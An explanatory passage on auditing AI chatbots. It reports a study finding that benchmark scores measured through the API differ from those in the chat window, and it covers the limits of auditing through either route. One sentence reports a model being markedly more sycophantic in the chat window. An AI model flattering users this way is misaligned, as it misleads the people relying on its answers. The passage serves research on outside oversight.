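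Even the same model can behave differently inside a finished product. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the ordinary chat window and through the API, the direct connection that software developers use. Across seven systems and nine benchmarks, accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. Some gaps were far larger, and on a test of sycophancy, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points worse in the chat window.

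Wang and colleagues then added system prompts that people had circulated online as the companies' own. This made the API's answers about as variable as those in the chat window, but the average absolute gap in accuracy only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4. The prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, and the researchers couldn't confirm that both routes led to exactly the same model, so they don't know what caused the gap. Whatever the cause, a rate that an outside auditor measures through the API may be wrong for the product that people use.

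The remaining option is to question the real chatbot through its chat window. This tests the whole product, but it is slow. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours. They also warn that a company's terms of service may forbid automated questioning, even for research. Because this method samples answers to the auditor's questions rather than to customers' questions, an outside auditor who wants to measure the violation rate in ordinary use still needs the operator to share a random sample of its log.
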